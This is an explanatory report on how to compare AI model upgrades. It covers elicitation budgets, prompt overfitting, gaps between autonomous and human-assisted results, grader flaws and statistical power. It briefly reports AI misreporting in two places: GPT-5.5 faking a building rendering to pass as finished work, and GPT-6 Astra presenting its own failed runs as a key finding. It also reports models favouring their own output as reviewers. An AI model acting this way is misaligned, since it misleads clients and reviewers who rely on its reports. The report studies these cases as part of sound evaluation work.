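AISI's 2026 advice recommends testing at several compute budgets and reporting the whole curve, because if the curve is still rising when testing stops, the score is only a lower bound. About 8% of the tasks in its cybersecurity tests were solved only after it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. To choose a limit, AISI and its partner Irregular suggest plotting the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It is high at small budgets, where few runs succeed, then falls as the budget grows, and rises again once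 the extra tokens mostly extend runs that will fail anyway.

In January 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a draft guide to benchmark testing, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced for public comment. The international network's July guidance, which builds on that draft, says that graders and scoring criteria should always be the same for every model. Prompts and settings should also be the same if the evaluator is comparing prompts, but they can differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do. Under that rule, a team choosing between two models should give each its own prompts and grade both with the same verifier.

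METR (2024) published an example protocol that includes guidelines on elicitation and on estimating ability when a gap may remain. METR's accompanying guide also warns that an evaluator who wrongly treats failures as spurious will overestimate the model.

### Tuning on the test

Elicitation is meaningless without limits on the search for a better prompt, because the best possible prompt for any test contains all the answers. Even without putting answers in the prompt, an evaluator who keeps adjusting it until the score rises is fitting it to those tasks, and the score no longer measures what the model can do on others.

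Luck alone can make one prompt look better than others. Suppose ten prompts are equally good, and the model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks with any of them. If the results are independent, the best of the ten will score about 58% on average. A team that tuned its older model this way would overestimate that model's score on new tasks by about 8 points, and would underestimate the gain from upgrading by the same amount.

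In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found this kind of problem in automatic scaffold tuning, where an agent repeatedly edits the scaffold after seeing the results. Tuning with access to the test results on 89 command-line tasks raised three models' average single-attempt score from 67.6% to 69.7%. With the original scaffold and up to five attempts with feedback, the models solved 87.1% of the tasks, compared with 79.0% for the best of five rounds of tuning. The tuned scaffolds brought no average gain on tasks kept out of the search. Tuning did bring large benefits in long games, where the agent could adapt the scaffold to each game and got detailed feedback.

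The same thing happened on a smaller scale with the Nova prompts. With automatically tuned prompts, the model made fewer errors on the team's basic test set, partly because it declined to answer more often, but its accuracy fell on a second set of questions. In the chess study, prompts that improved results on puzzles didn't lead to reliably better moves in games against a chess engine.

The standard way to avoid tuning to the test is to keep some tasks out of the tuning. The international network recommends three separate sets, with two to five tasks for exploration, 70–80% of the total for tuning, and 20–30% for one final measurement. Aali and colleagues kept the test questions away from their optimizers and still measured gains, so gains from tuning don't have to be an artefact of the test.

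The other reply is to fix the budget, giving both models the same number of hours, tuning runs and attempts. The evaluator then has the same opportunity to overfit with each, and readers know how much effort each score reflects. The comparison can be fair even though neither score is that model's maximum. Wang and colleagues add that the budget should include attempts made during tuning, since otherwise a tuned scaffold benefits from extra tries that weren't counted.

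Both safeguards have limits. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) hides the final test from the model doing the tuning, but notes that repeated feedback from the development tasks can still reward tricks that work only on one evaluation. It proposes varying the cases, the tools' behaviour and the verifier from run to run.

Small teams also run short of tasks. A team with 100 tasks that keeps 25 for the final measurement has a standard error of 10 points on a pass rate near 50%, which is too large for it to detect the gains from most upgrades. According to the network's guidance, the number of tasks in each set matters more than each set's share of the total. Where new tasks are easy to make, the team can replace the final set after each use. Lesort and colleagues, for example, published scripts that can build new puzzle sets from recent chess games.

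## Gains that appear in the code loop and not with people

A better model helps people only as far as they can use it. In the Retail tasks of HAS-Bench, the stronger model's lead nearly vanished when both models worked with a simulated customer, and real people can use even less of a model's ability. They leave out facts, misread or distrust good answers, and often lack time to check. These problems remain when the model improves, so an upgrade can raise the pass rate of autonomous runs but change little for someone using a chat window.

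### Medical advice from a chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), tested whether chatbots help ordinary people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a 20-year-old student with a sudden, severe headache. They agreed on the best course of action for each, using a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions each patient might have.

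Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK played the patient in up to two scenarios each. Bean and colleagues assigned them at random to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 answers.

The models also took the test alone, with the full text of each scenario in the prompt, and named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high as theirs. The models picked the right course of action 56.3% of the time when tested alone. Their users picked it less than 44.2% of the time, which was no better than the control group.

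| | Names a relevant condition alone | Names one while talking to a user | Picks the right course of action alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Some of the loss happened before the model answered. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts and found that in 16, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. One person playing a patient with gallstones never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Two others described a bleed around the brain to GPT-4o in very similar messages, but only one of them mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

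About as much was lost when users turned the models' suggestions into final answers. A relevant condition came up in roughly two thirds of the conversations, but in only about a third of the final answers. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of those were right. Users listed 1.33 conditions on average, and 38.7% of those were right, so they chose among the suggestions only slightly better than random. One participant explained a choice by saying the AI "seemed pretty confident".

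Someone choosing between these models by their solo scores would expect GPT-4o to beat Llama 3 by 16 points at picking the course of action. The published test statistics imply that the people using either model scored within about two points of the control group, and that the two groups were at most about 3 points apart. GPT-4o's lead was therefore at least about 13 points smaller with users than without them, which is the interaction effect.

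The gap between 94.9% and 34.5% probably overstates how much of the model's ability the users wasted. An answer counted as right if it included any condition on the doctors' list, with no penalty for wrong guesses, so longer lists had an advantage. The participants were also not ill. They were paid £2.25 to take part, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more carefully, or less carefully out of panic.

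Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with simulated users running on GPT-4o. These did better than people, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and the right course of action in 57.3%. Their choices of action were also strangely uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated users were right or all ten were wrong. How well they named conditions in a scenario was unrelated to how well people did. This is a problem for much of the evidence about interactive use, including HAS-Bench, SWE-INTERACT and the DeepSeek comparison, because it comes from simulated users.

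All three models are now very old. Bean and colleagues expected newer ones to score higher on medical benchmarks but thought it unclear whether real users would benefit. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with newer models and real people. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) comes closest, though it had no human participants. The models it tested, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, judged urgency 6.4 points better from messages written as a patient would write them than from exam-style questions. If informal wording doesn't hinder newer models, the remaining possible causes of poor results with real users are the facts patients leave out and what they do with the answer.

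*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the missing facts the "preformulation gap", which doctors close by taking a history. It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis after the referral letter and history matched the final one in 66 cases. A model that asked the gallstones patient where it hurt would be taking part of a history, but an exam question that supplies the whole history can't test whether a model asks for missing facts.

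### Professionals who overrule the model

Experts can also gain little from working with AI. Bean and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and a 2024 study in which a language model improved physicians' diagnoses only marginally. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the professionals using it.

A simple calculation shows how this affects an upgrade. Let m be the model's accuracy and h the person's. Suppose the person replaces the model's answer with their own in a share d of cases, without being able to tell when the model is wrong. Then

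accuracy together = (1 − d)m + dh

If a person is right 70% of the time and overrules the model in a random 40% of cases, upgrading the model from 80% to 90% accuracy raises their joint accuracy from 76% to 82%. The gain shrinks from 10 points to 6, and the pair does worse than the new model alone. Random overruling can never make the pair more accurate than the better of the two. To do better, the person has to overrule the model mainly when it is wrong.

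*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were in tasks that involved making a decision, and tasks that involved creating something did significantly better. Combinations also tended to gain when the person was better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better than the person. An upgrade that makes a model better than its user could therefore turn a gain from working together into a loss.

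Those experiments came out between 2020 and mid-2023, so most of them involved systems quite unlike today's chatbots. Later medical trials have had mixed results, and *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* describes the early ones as divergent. The most favourable is *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students. Students with a language model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for students without one. On a case of a rare blood vessel disease, the figures were 85.3% and zero.

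Medical students probably know which details of a case matter and can recognise a plausible diagnosis. The Oxford participants had neither advantage. The students also had a lot to learn from the model, since nobody in the control group solved the rare case, and they may have had too little confidence in their own answers to overrule it.

Trusting the model more doesn't solve the problem either. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians each worked through 16 dermatology questions with a model's answer and its sources. The invitation didn't disclose that some of the answers were wrong. The physicians became more accurate overall but also accepted wrong advice. A person who accepts every answer passes on the full gain from an upgrade, but adds reading time without correcting any errors.

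### Developers who were slower with AI

For software developers, that time can matter more than accuracy. From February to June 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers chose tasks from their own projects, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Bowley (2026) points out in *METR's developer productivity research* that the developers thought AI had sped them up.

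The slowdown result came soon after METR published research showing that AI systems could complete tasks that take people one to two hours. The two findings are compatible because the time-horizon tests record only whether the model finishes the task, while a developer also has to explain the job, wait, read the result and repair it. METR (2025) worried that readers would take the slowdown as proof that AI was not capable.

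Suppose a task takes T minutes by hand, the model gets it right with probability p, and explaining the task and checking the result takes r minutes either way. If the developer does the task by hand whenever the model fails, then

average time with AI = r + (1 − p)T

AI saves time only if r is less than pT. If a task takes 60 minutes by hand (T), explaining and checking take 40 minutes (r), and the model succeeds half the time (p), the developer averages 70 minutes with AI, 17% slower than working by hand. An upgrade that raises p to 80% cuts the average to 52 minutes, 13% faster than working by hand. Even a perfect model couldn't get below 40 minutes unless the developer spent less time on checking. A 30-point gain in autonomous success would therefore look modest to that developer. For a developer who needs only ten minutes to explain and check, the same upgrade would cut the average from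 40 minutes to 22.

This account is idealised, and METR's follow-up can't test it. In August 2025 METR started a second trial, in which 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, submitted more than 800 tasks. The ten returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new ones took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect. Bowley objects to posts that used these figures to announce an 18% productivity boost, and METR calls the data an unreliable signal.

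The trial ran into trouble because developers had come to depend on AI. Some declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without, which would have shown the largest savings. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers more selective. Some worked on something else while an agent ran, which made their recorded task times unreliable.

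METR thinks that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, and that its raw estimates are probably too low. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to correct for the missing tasks and developers, and estimated a speedup of about 20% using assumptions deliberately set on the high side.

Even if the true change between the two trials were known, it couldn't be attributed to better models alone. Agents such as Claude Code and Codex became much more common during 2025, developers had months of extra practice, and the tasks they submitted changed. Neither trial randomised which model people used. The 2025 slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025, so it is little evidence of what developers gain from AI now. It still shows that impressions can be unreliable, because the developers were wrong about the direction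 of the effect, not just its size.

### Practice, and whether people pick the better model

If extra practice accounts for some of the change, more experienced users should do better with the same model. Anthropic (2026) looked for this in a million Claude.ai conversations from 5 to 12 February 2026. Claude again judged whether each conversation succeeded. People who had signed up at least six months earlier succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than newer users.

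Experienced users also bring different work to Claude. When Anthropic compared people only within the same narrow type of task, the difference fell to about 3 points. It was about 4 points after also controlling for the model, the kind of use and the country, so the difference isn't due to experienced users choosing a stronger model.

Anthropic suggests that people learn to use the model better, and the data fit that. Longer-term users were more likely to work through several drafts with Claude and much less likely to hand over a whole task. But people who got poor results may have given up before six months, and the earliest users may have been more technical from the start. Following the same people over time would separate these explanations better than comparing two groups in one week.

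If skill does explain the 4 points, some of a model's apparent performance in interactive use comes from the user. These figures don't show whether skilled users also gain more from an upgrade. They may gain more because they know how to draw out a new model's abilities, or less because they had already made up for the old one's weaknesses. Some of their habits will also be out of date, like an old prompt in a pipeline. A company that tests a new model with its most enthusiastic staff could easily measure a different gain from the one its other employees will see.

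Many people also don't use the strongest model available to them. Paying Claude.ai users in Anthropic's sample used Opus, then the company's most capable class of model, in 51% of their conversations. The share was 55% for computer and mathematical tasks and 45% for educational ones. Sonnet was the default, so people who never switched models didn't benefit from improvements to Opus.

In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Zvi judges that Claude Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, and recommends Fable for long or difficult tasks. A benchmark of difficult tasks can therefore show a gain that someone asking for a dinner recipe wouldn't notice.

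### Scores from programs and scores from people

Sometimes people don't notice a gain because the automatic score exaggerated it. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture and video editing. Human evaluators judge whether each result is at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 met that standard on 8.3% of projects and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%.

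The team also tried using AI judges instead of people. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the judges scored Opus 4.8 about two and a half times too high and GPT-5.5 almost three times too high. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building, while its 3D model was flawed. Catching that means opening the 3D model in the right software and looking at the geometry, which AI judges are bad at.

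The judges did rank the models correctly, so a team could still use them to pick the best one. But they would mislead a team that wanted to know how much an upgrade was worth. The best earlier system, Claude Opus 4.6, had scored 4.2% with human evaluators. If a judge multiplied every score by 2.5, the gain from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 would appear as about 10 points instead of 4, and the extra 6 points would be work that no client would accept. (Even the 4 points aren't all due to the model, since the newer models also had a stronger scaffold.)

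*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October 2026 round of Epoch AI's tests of models on its own work. That round had six models and 11 tasks, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place, each meeting 65% of the criteria for staff work on average. In the November round, Hong found that their successors, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 82% and 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

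OpenAI's own figures rank the models differently. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 and 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work. The upgrade from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra therefore brought a gain on OpenAI's chosen benchmark but none in Epoch's averages.

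The evidence for that contrast is weak. Epoch's averages come from few tasks, which may have differed between the two rounds. Fable's score on Agents' Last Exam covers only 113 of the 122 tasks, because the leaderboard excluded nine that used a fallback model. The 17-point difference in November is better evidence, since both models were measured against the same staff standard in the same round.

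Part of the disagreement probably comes from how detailed the instructions are in each test. Hong, Burnham and Bye found that models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that calls for judgement. OpenAI reports that Astra passed more than twice as many tasks as Fable on a legal benchmark in which every task comes with a detailed brief. The people at Epoch who plan research or design charts rarely get such a brief, so a model that excels at following one may not help them much.

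Fable 5.2 missed 18% of the criteria and Astra 35%, so a person would notice the 17-point gap as about twice as many faults to find and fix in Astra's work. Some faults are also much harder to find than others. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A reader who saw only the write-up could easily have believed that claim.

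Using models as reviewers wouldn't remove this burden yet, because Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. Even when a model makes fewer faults, a person still has to check its work until the faults are rare enough to ignore. Epoch reached that point on one task, making basic charts. Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, so Epoch dropped the task from the test and now partly automates it.

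## Experiments that show which part is the bottleneck

A team whose model upgrade helped its staff but not its pipeline can look for the cause by changing one part of the set-up at a time. The team starts by running the four-cell experiment, which tests the older and newer models in both settings on the same tasks, with the same grader and cost limit.

The cost limit should cover the whole task, because a conversation calls the model again after every message. The team should also record how many minutes the person spends, since an upgrade can save time without raising the pass rate. The limit must also be high enough for the model to finish the task. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) describes a data-cleaning task that required the model to write out 750 rows at about 54 tokens each, or roughly 40,000 tokens. The output limit was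 6,000 tokens for some models and 12,000 for others, which capped their scores at about 0.26 and 0.46 out of 1, and the best model scored 0.13.

Running a known correct solution through the set-up can reveal that it fails correct work, and running an agent that does nothing can reveal that it passes runs in which no work was done. On τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, Zhang and colleagues found that an empty run passes 5 of the 115 retail tasks.

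### Changing what the person contributes

The simplest test of the person's role is to save every message that people typed to the older model and send the same messages, word for word, to the newer one. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, did this with image generators. They gave 1,893 people a target image and at least ten tries to reproduce it by writing prompts. Chance decided whether a person worked with OpenAI's DALL-E 2 or its successor, DALL-E 3. The gain splits into two parts:

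gain = (newer model with old prompts − older model with old prompts) + (newer model with new prompts − newer model with old prompts)

Running prompts written for the older model on DALL-E 3 produced 51% of the gain. The other 49% came from people writing different prompts once they saw what the better model could do. In a third group, GPT-4 rewrote people's prompts before DALL-E 3 received them, which eliminated 58% of the improvement.

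Replaying prompts was easy there because the image models had no memory of earlier ones. In a conversation, a message like "no, the other function" makes sense only after a particular reply. A team can avoid this problem by replaying only the opening messages, or by giving both models the same saved conversation and comparing their next steps.

Another test gives the agent, at the start, every fact the person supplied along the way. *Ambig-SWE* (2025), a model for this test, ran 500 software issues in three settings. The agent got the full issue, a summary with details missing, or that summary plus a simulated user who had the full issue and answered questions. The difference in results between the first two settings is the value of the missing facts, and the third shows how much of that value the agent recovers by asking. The simulated user also knew which files needed changing and would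 say so if asked. A team measuring the effect of missing requirements should leave out such hints about the solution.

Huang and colleagues estimated the value of answers without a simulated user. When an agent asked a question during an unclear task, they replaced the result of that run with the average result of the same model and scaffold on the complete version:

estimated success = average of (1 − C) × J + C × F

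J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if not, C is 1 if the agent asked a question, and F is the success rate with complete instructions. The estimate is easy to compute, but it assumes that the answer supplies all the missing information and that the agent then works as well as if it had known this from the start.

An agent may also learn a requirement but fail to build it. *SWE-Clar* (2026), which has agents question a client and then write the software alone, measures understanding separately by adding a run in which the agent only answers questions about what the client wants. If the newer model answers those questions better but its software is no better, the bottleneck is programming.

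The team can also restrict what the person may say. In one version the person reports only pass or fail, in the next they may also point to the error, and in the last they write freely. The tasks and number of attempts stay the same, and Seq@K can serve as the score. Yen and colleagues note that such a score is well defined only if the report specifies the verifier, the way the prompt is built and the attempt budget. A script can replace the person in the pass/fail version.

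People also give wrong information. *The First Step of Decision Making* (She, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of planning problems in which a simulated user answers questions about the same problem under six conditions, with information that is complete, partial, uncertain, wrong, conflicting or unavailable. In one example, a production planner reports a factory's normal capacity but forgets the scheduled overtime, so the model recommends outsourcing work the factory could have done. A model that gains only when the information is complete may disappoint a team whose staff often misremember.

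### Changing the agent's side

Swapping the scaffold means running both models in a second scaffold, keeping the prompts, tools and limits the same as far as possible. Changing the prompts too would test two things at once. Zhang and colleagues ran three models in the four scaffolds that τ-bench ships with, on the same 15 retail tasks. GPT-4o scored 0.667 in one scaffold and 0.400 in another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led Claude Haiku 4.5 by one task in three of the scaffolds and by three tasks in the fourth, a small difference given how much these scores vary by chance.

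Retuning means giving both models the same number of hours or tuning runs, on tasks outside the final test. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* showed the need for this in 2022, when it compared three ways of putting a multiple-choice question to a model. The 175-billion-parameter OPT and a 52-billion-parameter model from Anthropic scored within 3 points of each other with two of the methods and almost 40 points apart with the third. When each model used the method that suited it best, they were 12 points apart.

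Restarting from a correct intermediate state shows which part of a run causes failures. The team saves the files, database and history partway through a successful run and starts both models from there. If errors are equally likely at every step, halving the remaining work should raise the success rate to its square root, so a model that passes 20% of full tasks should pass about 45% from the halfway point. A much larger rise points to an obstacle in the first half.

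GPT-4o ran into such an obstacle in one of Zhang and colleagues' data-cleaning tasks. In all 30 runs it began by requesting page 0 from a service that numbers its pages from 1. In 14 runs it then tried page 1, got the rows, removed the duplicates perfectly and solved the task. In the other 16 it kept repeating the failed request and finally submitted an empty file. The model would probably clean the data very well if it were restarted with the first page already loaded, so a benchmark score of 47% would understate its ability to clean data.

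Rescoring with partial credit needs no new runs, so it makes sense to do it first and check the grader at the same time. In the same benchmark, the original grader gave a file of invented records 0.987, the same score as the correct file, because it checked the format and never compared the records with the true ones. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, found a milder problem in τ-bench, whose grader compares the final state of a database with the expected one. People who played the customer thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the grader failed, and thought it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those that the grader passed. The customers aren't always right either, since they may not notice a wrong entry in the database.

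### What each explanation predicts

This table covers a gain that appears in interactive use but hardly at all in autonomous runs. The first two prediction columns are about the gain in interactive use, and the other five are about the gain in autonomous runs.

| Explanation | Replay the messages | Person says only pass or fail | All facts at the start | Different scaffold | Equal retuning | Restart midway | Partial credit |
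|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors pile up over a long run | same | shrinks | same | same | same | grows if scores were near zero | grows |
| The scaffold returns too little feedback | same | shrinks | same | grows if it returns more | same | same | same |
| The task description lacks a requirement | same | shrinks | grows | same | same | may grow | may grow |
| People help the newer model better | shrinks | shrinks | same | same | same | same | same |
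| The scaffold lacks a tool or forces steps | same | same | same | grows | same | same | may grow |
| Prompts or limits suit the older model | same | may shrink | same | may grow | grows | may grow | may grow |
| Scores are near the floor or the grader is too coarse | same | may shrink | may grow | may grow | may grow | grows | grows |

Many bottlenecks produce similar results, so a single test rarely identifies the cause. For example, limiting the person to saying "pass" or "fail" shrinks the interactive gain whether the bottleneck is thin feedback or a missing requirement. Giving the agent all the facts at the start distinguishes the two.

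When a gain appears only in autonomous runs, the same tests can be run in the interactive setting. If the gain appears there once the person's first message contains the complete specification, the newer model was no better than the older one at finding out what the person wanted. If it appears only when the person accepts every answer, people were overruling good answers.

### A worked diagnosis

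In this invented example, a company whose agent fixes bugs in billing software tests an upgrade on 400 tasks. The pass rate rises from 40% to 65% in interactive use and from 20% to 23% in autonomous runs. The interaction effect, which is the difference between the two gains, is +22 points.

The company can rule out two explanations with arithmetic. If the upgrade had multiplied the odds of success by the same amount in both settings, the autonomous pass rate would have risen from 20% to about 41%, not 23%, so the difference isn't just an artefact of measuring gains in percentage points. The formula for accumulating errors doesn't fit either if people catch the same share of errors with both models, because the interactive figures then imply an autonomous pass rate of about 47%. To fit 23%, people would have to catch 43% of the older model's errors and 71% of the newer one's, which means that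 the newer model makes much better use of what people tell it, or that people tell it more useful things.

The tests then give these results:

| Invented results | Older model | Newer model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive, person writes freely | 40% | 65% | +25 |
| Interactive, older model's messages replayed | 40% | 61% | +21 |
| Interactive, person may only point to the error | 33% | 54% | +21 |
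| Interactive, person says only pass or fail | 24% | 29% | +5 |
| Autonomous, original set-up | 20% | 23% | +3 |
| Autonomous, all facts at the start | 27% | 31% | +4 |
| Autonomous, different scaffold | 21% | 25% | +4 |
| Autonomous, both models retuned | 25% | 28% | +3 |
| Autonomous, restarted halfway | 43% | 48% | +5 |
| Autonomous, partial credit | 51% | 56% | +5 |

With 400 tasks, the company can't distinguish a 3-point gain from a 5-point gain, so it treats all the small gains as the same. Replaying the messages lowers the pass rate by only 4 points, so people were not giving the newer model much better help. Adding the facts and retuning each raise both models' pass rates without widening the gap. The restart raises each pass rate to roughly its square root, so the errors don't cluster in the first half.

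The large jump in the gain, from 5 points to 21, comes when the feedback goes from pass/fail to pointing to the error. The company checks what its scaffold returns after a failed test and finds only the word "failed". The second scaffold had the same flaw, so switching to it made no difference.

A diagnosis like this is a guess until the company repairs the suspected part. The company changes the scaffold to return the name of the failed test and the line where the program stopped, then runs both models again. The older model now passes 31% and the newer one 51%, a gain of 20 points, so the company can stop looking for the bottleneck.

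### When two causes act together

A second invented company gets the same four starting numbers, but none of its tests widens the autonomous gain by more than 2 points. Its scaffold also returns only "failed", and it stops every run after a number of turns that someone chose for the older model. The company tries each repair alone and then both together:

| Invented autonomous results | Old turn limit | Higher turn limit |
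|---|---|---|
| Scaffold returns "failed" | 20% → 23% (+3) | 21% → 25% (+4) |
| Scaffold returns a full error report | 22% → 27% (+5) | 30% → 54% (+24) |

A full report doesn't help much when the run ends before the model can act on it, and extra turns don't help when the model spends them guessing. A company that tested one fix at a time would therefore have wrongly ruled out both causes.

The remedy is to make every plausible repair at once. If the gain still doesn't appear, the cause isn't on the list. If it does, the company undoes each repair in turn, keeping the others, to see which ones mattered. With seven repairs this takes eight set-ups, while testing every combination would take 128. This method can also mislead when two repairs solve the same problem. For example, if a better error report or a debugging tool would each let the model find the fault, removing only one changes nothing,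 so the company also needs to try removing both.

Zhang and colleagues found a real case of two causes in their data-cleaning benchmark. The original scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result itself. The original grader looked only at the format. They changed each part separately and then together, for seven models. The gain from GPT-4o to GPT-5, on a scale from 0 to 1, was:

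| | Original grader | Comparison with the true records |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold does the work | 0 | 0 |
| Model does the work | +0.15 | +0.60 |

With the original scaffold, all seven models submitted identical files, so no grader could have distinguished the models. With the original grader, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.52 for submissions that were entirely wrong. The experiment covered one task with five runs per cell, so the figures are rough, but the identical files are strong evidence that the scaffold determined what was submitted.

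### How many tasks it takes

Most of the four-cell tables in the literature are too small to support the conclusions people want to draw from them. If a cell has N separate tasks and a pass rate of p, the variance of the measured pass rate is p(1 − p)/N, which is 0.25/N when p is near 50%. The interaction effect adds and subtracts four such rates. If they are independent, their variances add up:

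variance = 4 × 0.25/N = 1/N, so standard error = 1/√N

With 100 tasks per cell the standard error is 10 points, and the 95% interval is about 20 points either way. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, the effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors. For an effect of 10 points:

N = (2.8/0.10)² = 784 tasks per cell

The experiment would take 3,136 runs, half of them with a person. Detecting an effect of 5 points would take four times as many. About 160 tasks per cell would be enough to detect the invented effect of 22 points.

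The two opposite effects in HAS-Bench have wide intervals, calculated here from the pass rates that Wu and colleagues report, treating the cells as independent. The Research effect of +20 points, measured on 30 tasks, has an interval of about ±29, so it could be anything from −9 to +49. The Retail effect of −20, measured on 94 tasks, has an interval of about ±18, from −38 to −2, which only just excludes zero. The benchmark also has six domains, and even if none had a real effect, there would be about a 26% chance that at least one of six such intervals excluded zero.

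Using the same tasks in all four cells narrows the interval, because a task that is hard in one cell tends to be hard in the others. For each task, the team calculates its own interaction effect:

d = (newer − older, interactive) − (newer − older, autonomous)

The standard error is then the standard deviation of d divided by √N. If the results of every pair of cells have a correlation of r across tasks, the variance falls from 1/N to (1 − r)/N. With a correlation of 0.5, the number of tasks needed falls from 784 to 392.

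HAS-Bench used the same tasks in every cell, and its published rescue rates, which show how many tasks each model gained and lost when it got a partner, are enough to do part of this calculation. Accounting for these gains and losses narrows the Retail interval from ±18 to about ±15, so the effect lies between about −35 and −6. The Research interval stays at ±29 because a model's result on a task without a partner barely predicts its result with one, so pairing doesn't narrow it. Task-by-task results for both models could narrow the Retail interval further.

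Pairing tasks and repeating runs can make smaller differences detectable. Arjmandi compared scaffolds on the same 80 tasks, with the same model and two runs per task on each side, and planned to detect average differences of about 12 points. With separate tasks and one run each, a study with 80 tasks per side could detect only differences of about 22 points or more. Arjmandi compared only two cells, however, and an interaction effect has twice the variance of a single gain.

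The variety of tasks matters as well as their number. Hardy and colleagues project that, for ranking models across varied work, drawing the same number of tasks from nine benchmarks instead of one raises the ranking's reliability from 0.44 to 0.75.

### Noise between identical runs

The same model can also score differently on the same tasks in the same scaffold. Zhang and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice on 15 τ-bench tasks without changing anything, and its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867 because two tasks changed from fail to pass. A comparison of two models could therefore show a 13-point gain from run-to-run variation alone.

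Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the variation between runs on a much larger scale. They ran three models in two scaffolds ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, at two temperature settings (temperature controls the randomness of the model's word choices). The highest and lowest scores for the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to 0, which should make a model repeat itself exactly, didn't remove the variation, partly because the servers running the models do arithmetic slightly differently each time. Two runs of the same task typically diverged within the first few percent of their text and could end with different solutions.

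*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues, which found that detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36. Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed, just as it quadruples the number of tasks needed.

*WatchPoint* (2026), a web programming benchmark, contains an accidental check of the same thing. It compared an agent alone with the same agent plus a simulated user who speaks only after the first attempt has failed, so the first attempts should have matched. But on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%), the first attempt passed in one condition and failed in the other, and for another model the share was 12.7%. In one project, the first-attempt pass rates in the two conditions were 60% and 25%.

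If two identical runs disagree on a share f of tasks (the flip rate), chance adds a variance of f/2 per task to each cell and 2f/N to the interaction effect, where N is the number of tasks per cell. With f at 11.5% and 100 tasks per cell, the standard error from rerun noise is about 5 points, so repeating the whole experiment on the same tasks could move the interaction effect by 10 points or more. The DeepSeek upgrade that Liu and colleagues tested on 101 tasks had effects of +11.9, +5.0 and −2.0 in three scaffolds. If their tasks were about as noisy as WatchPoint's, chance alone could account for much of that spread.

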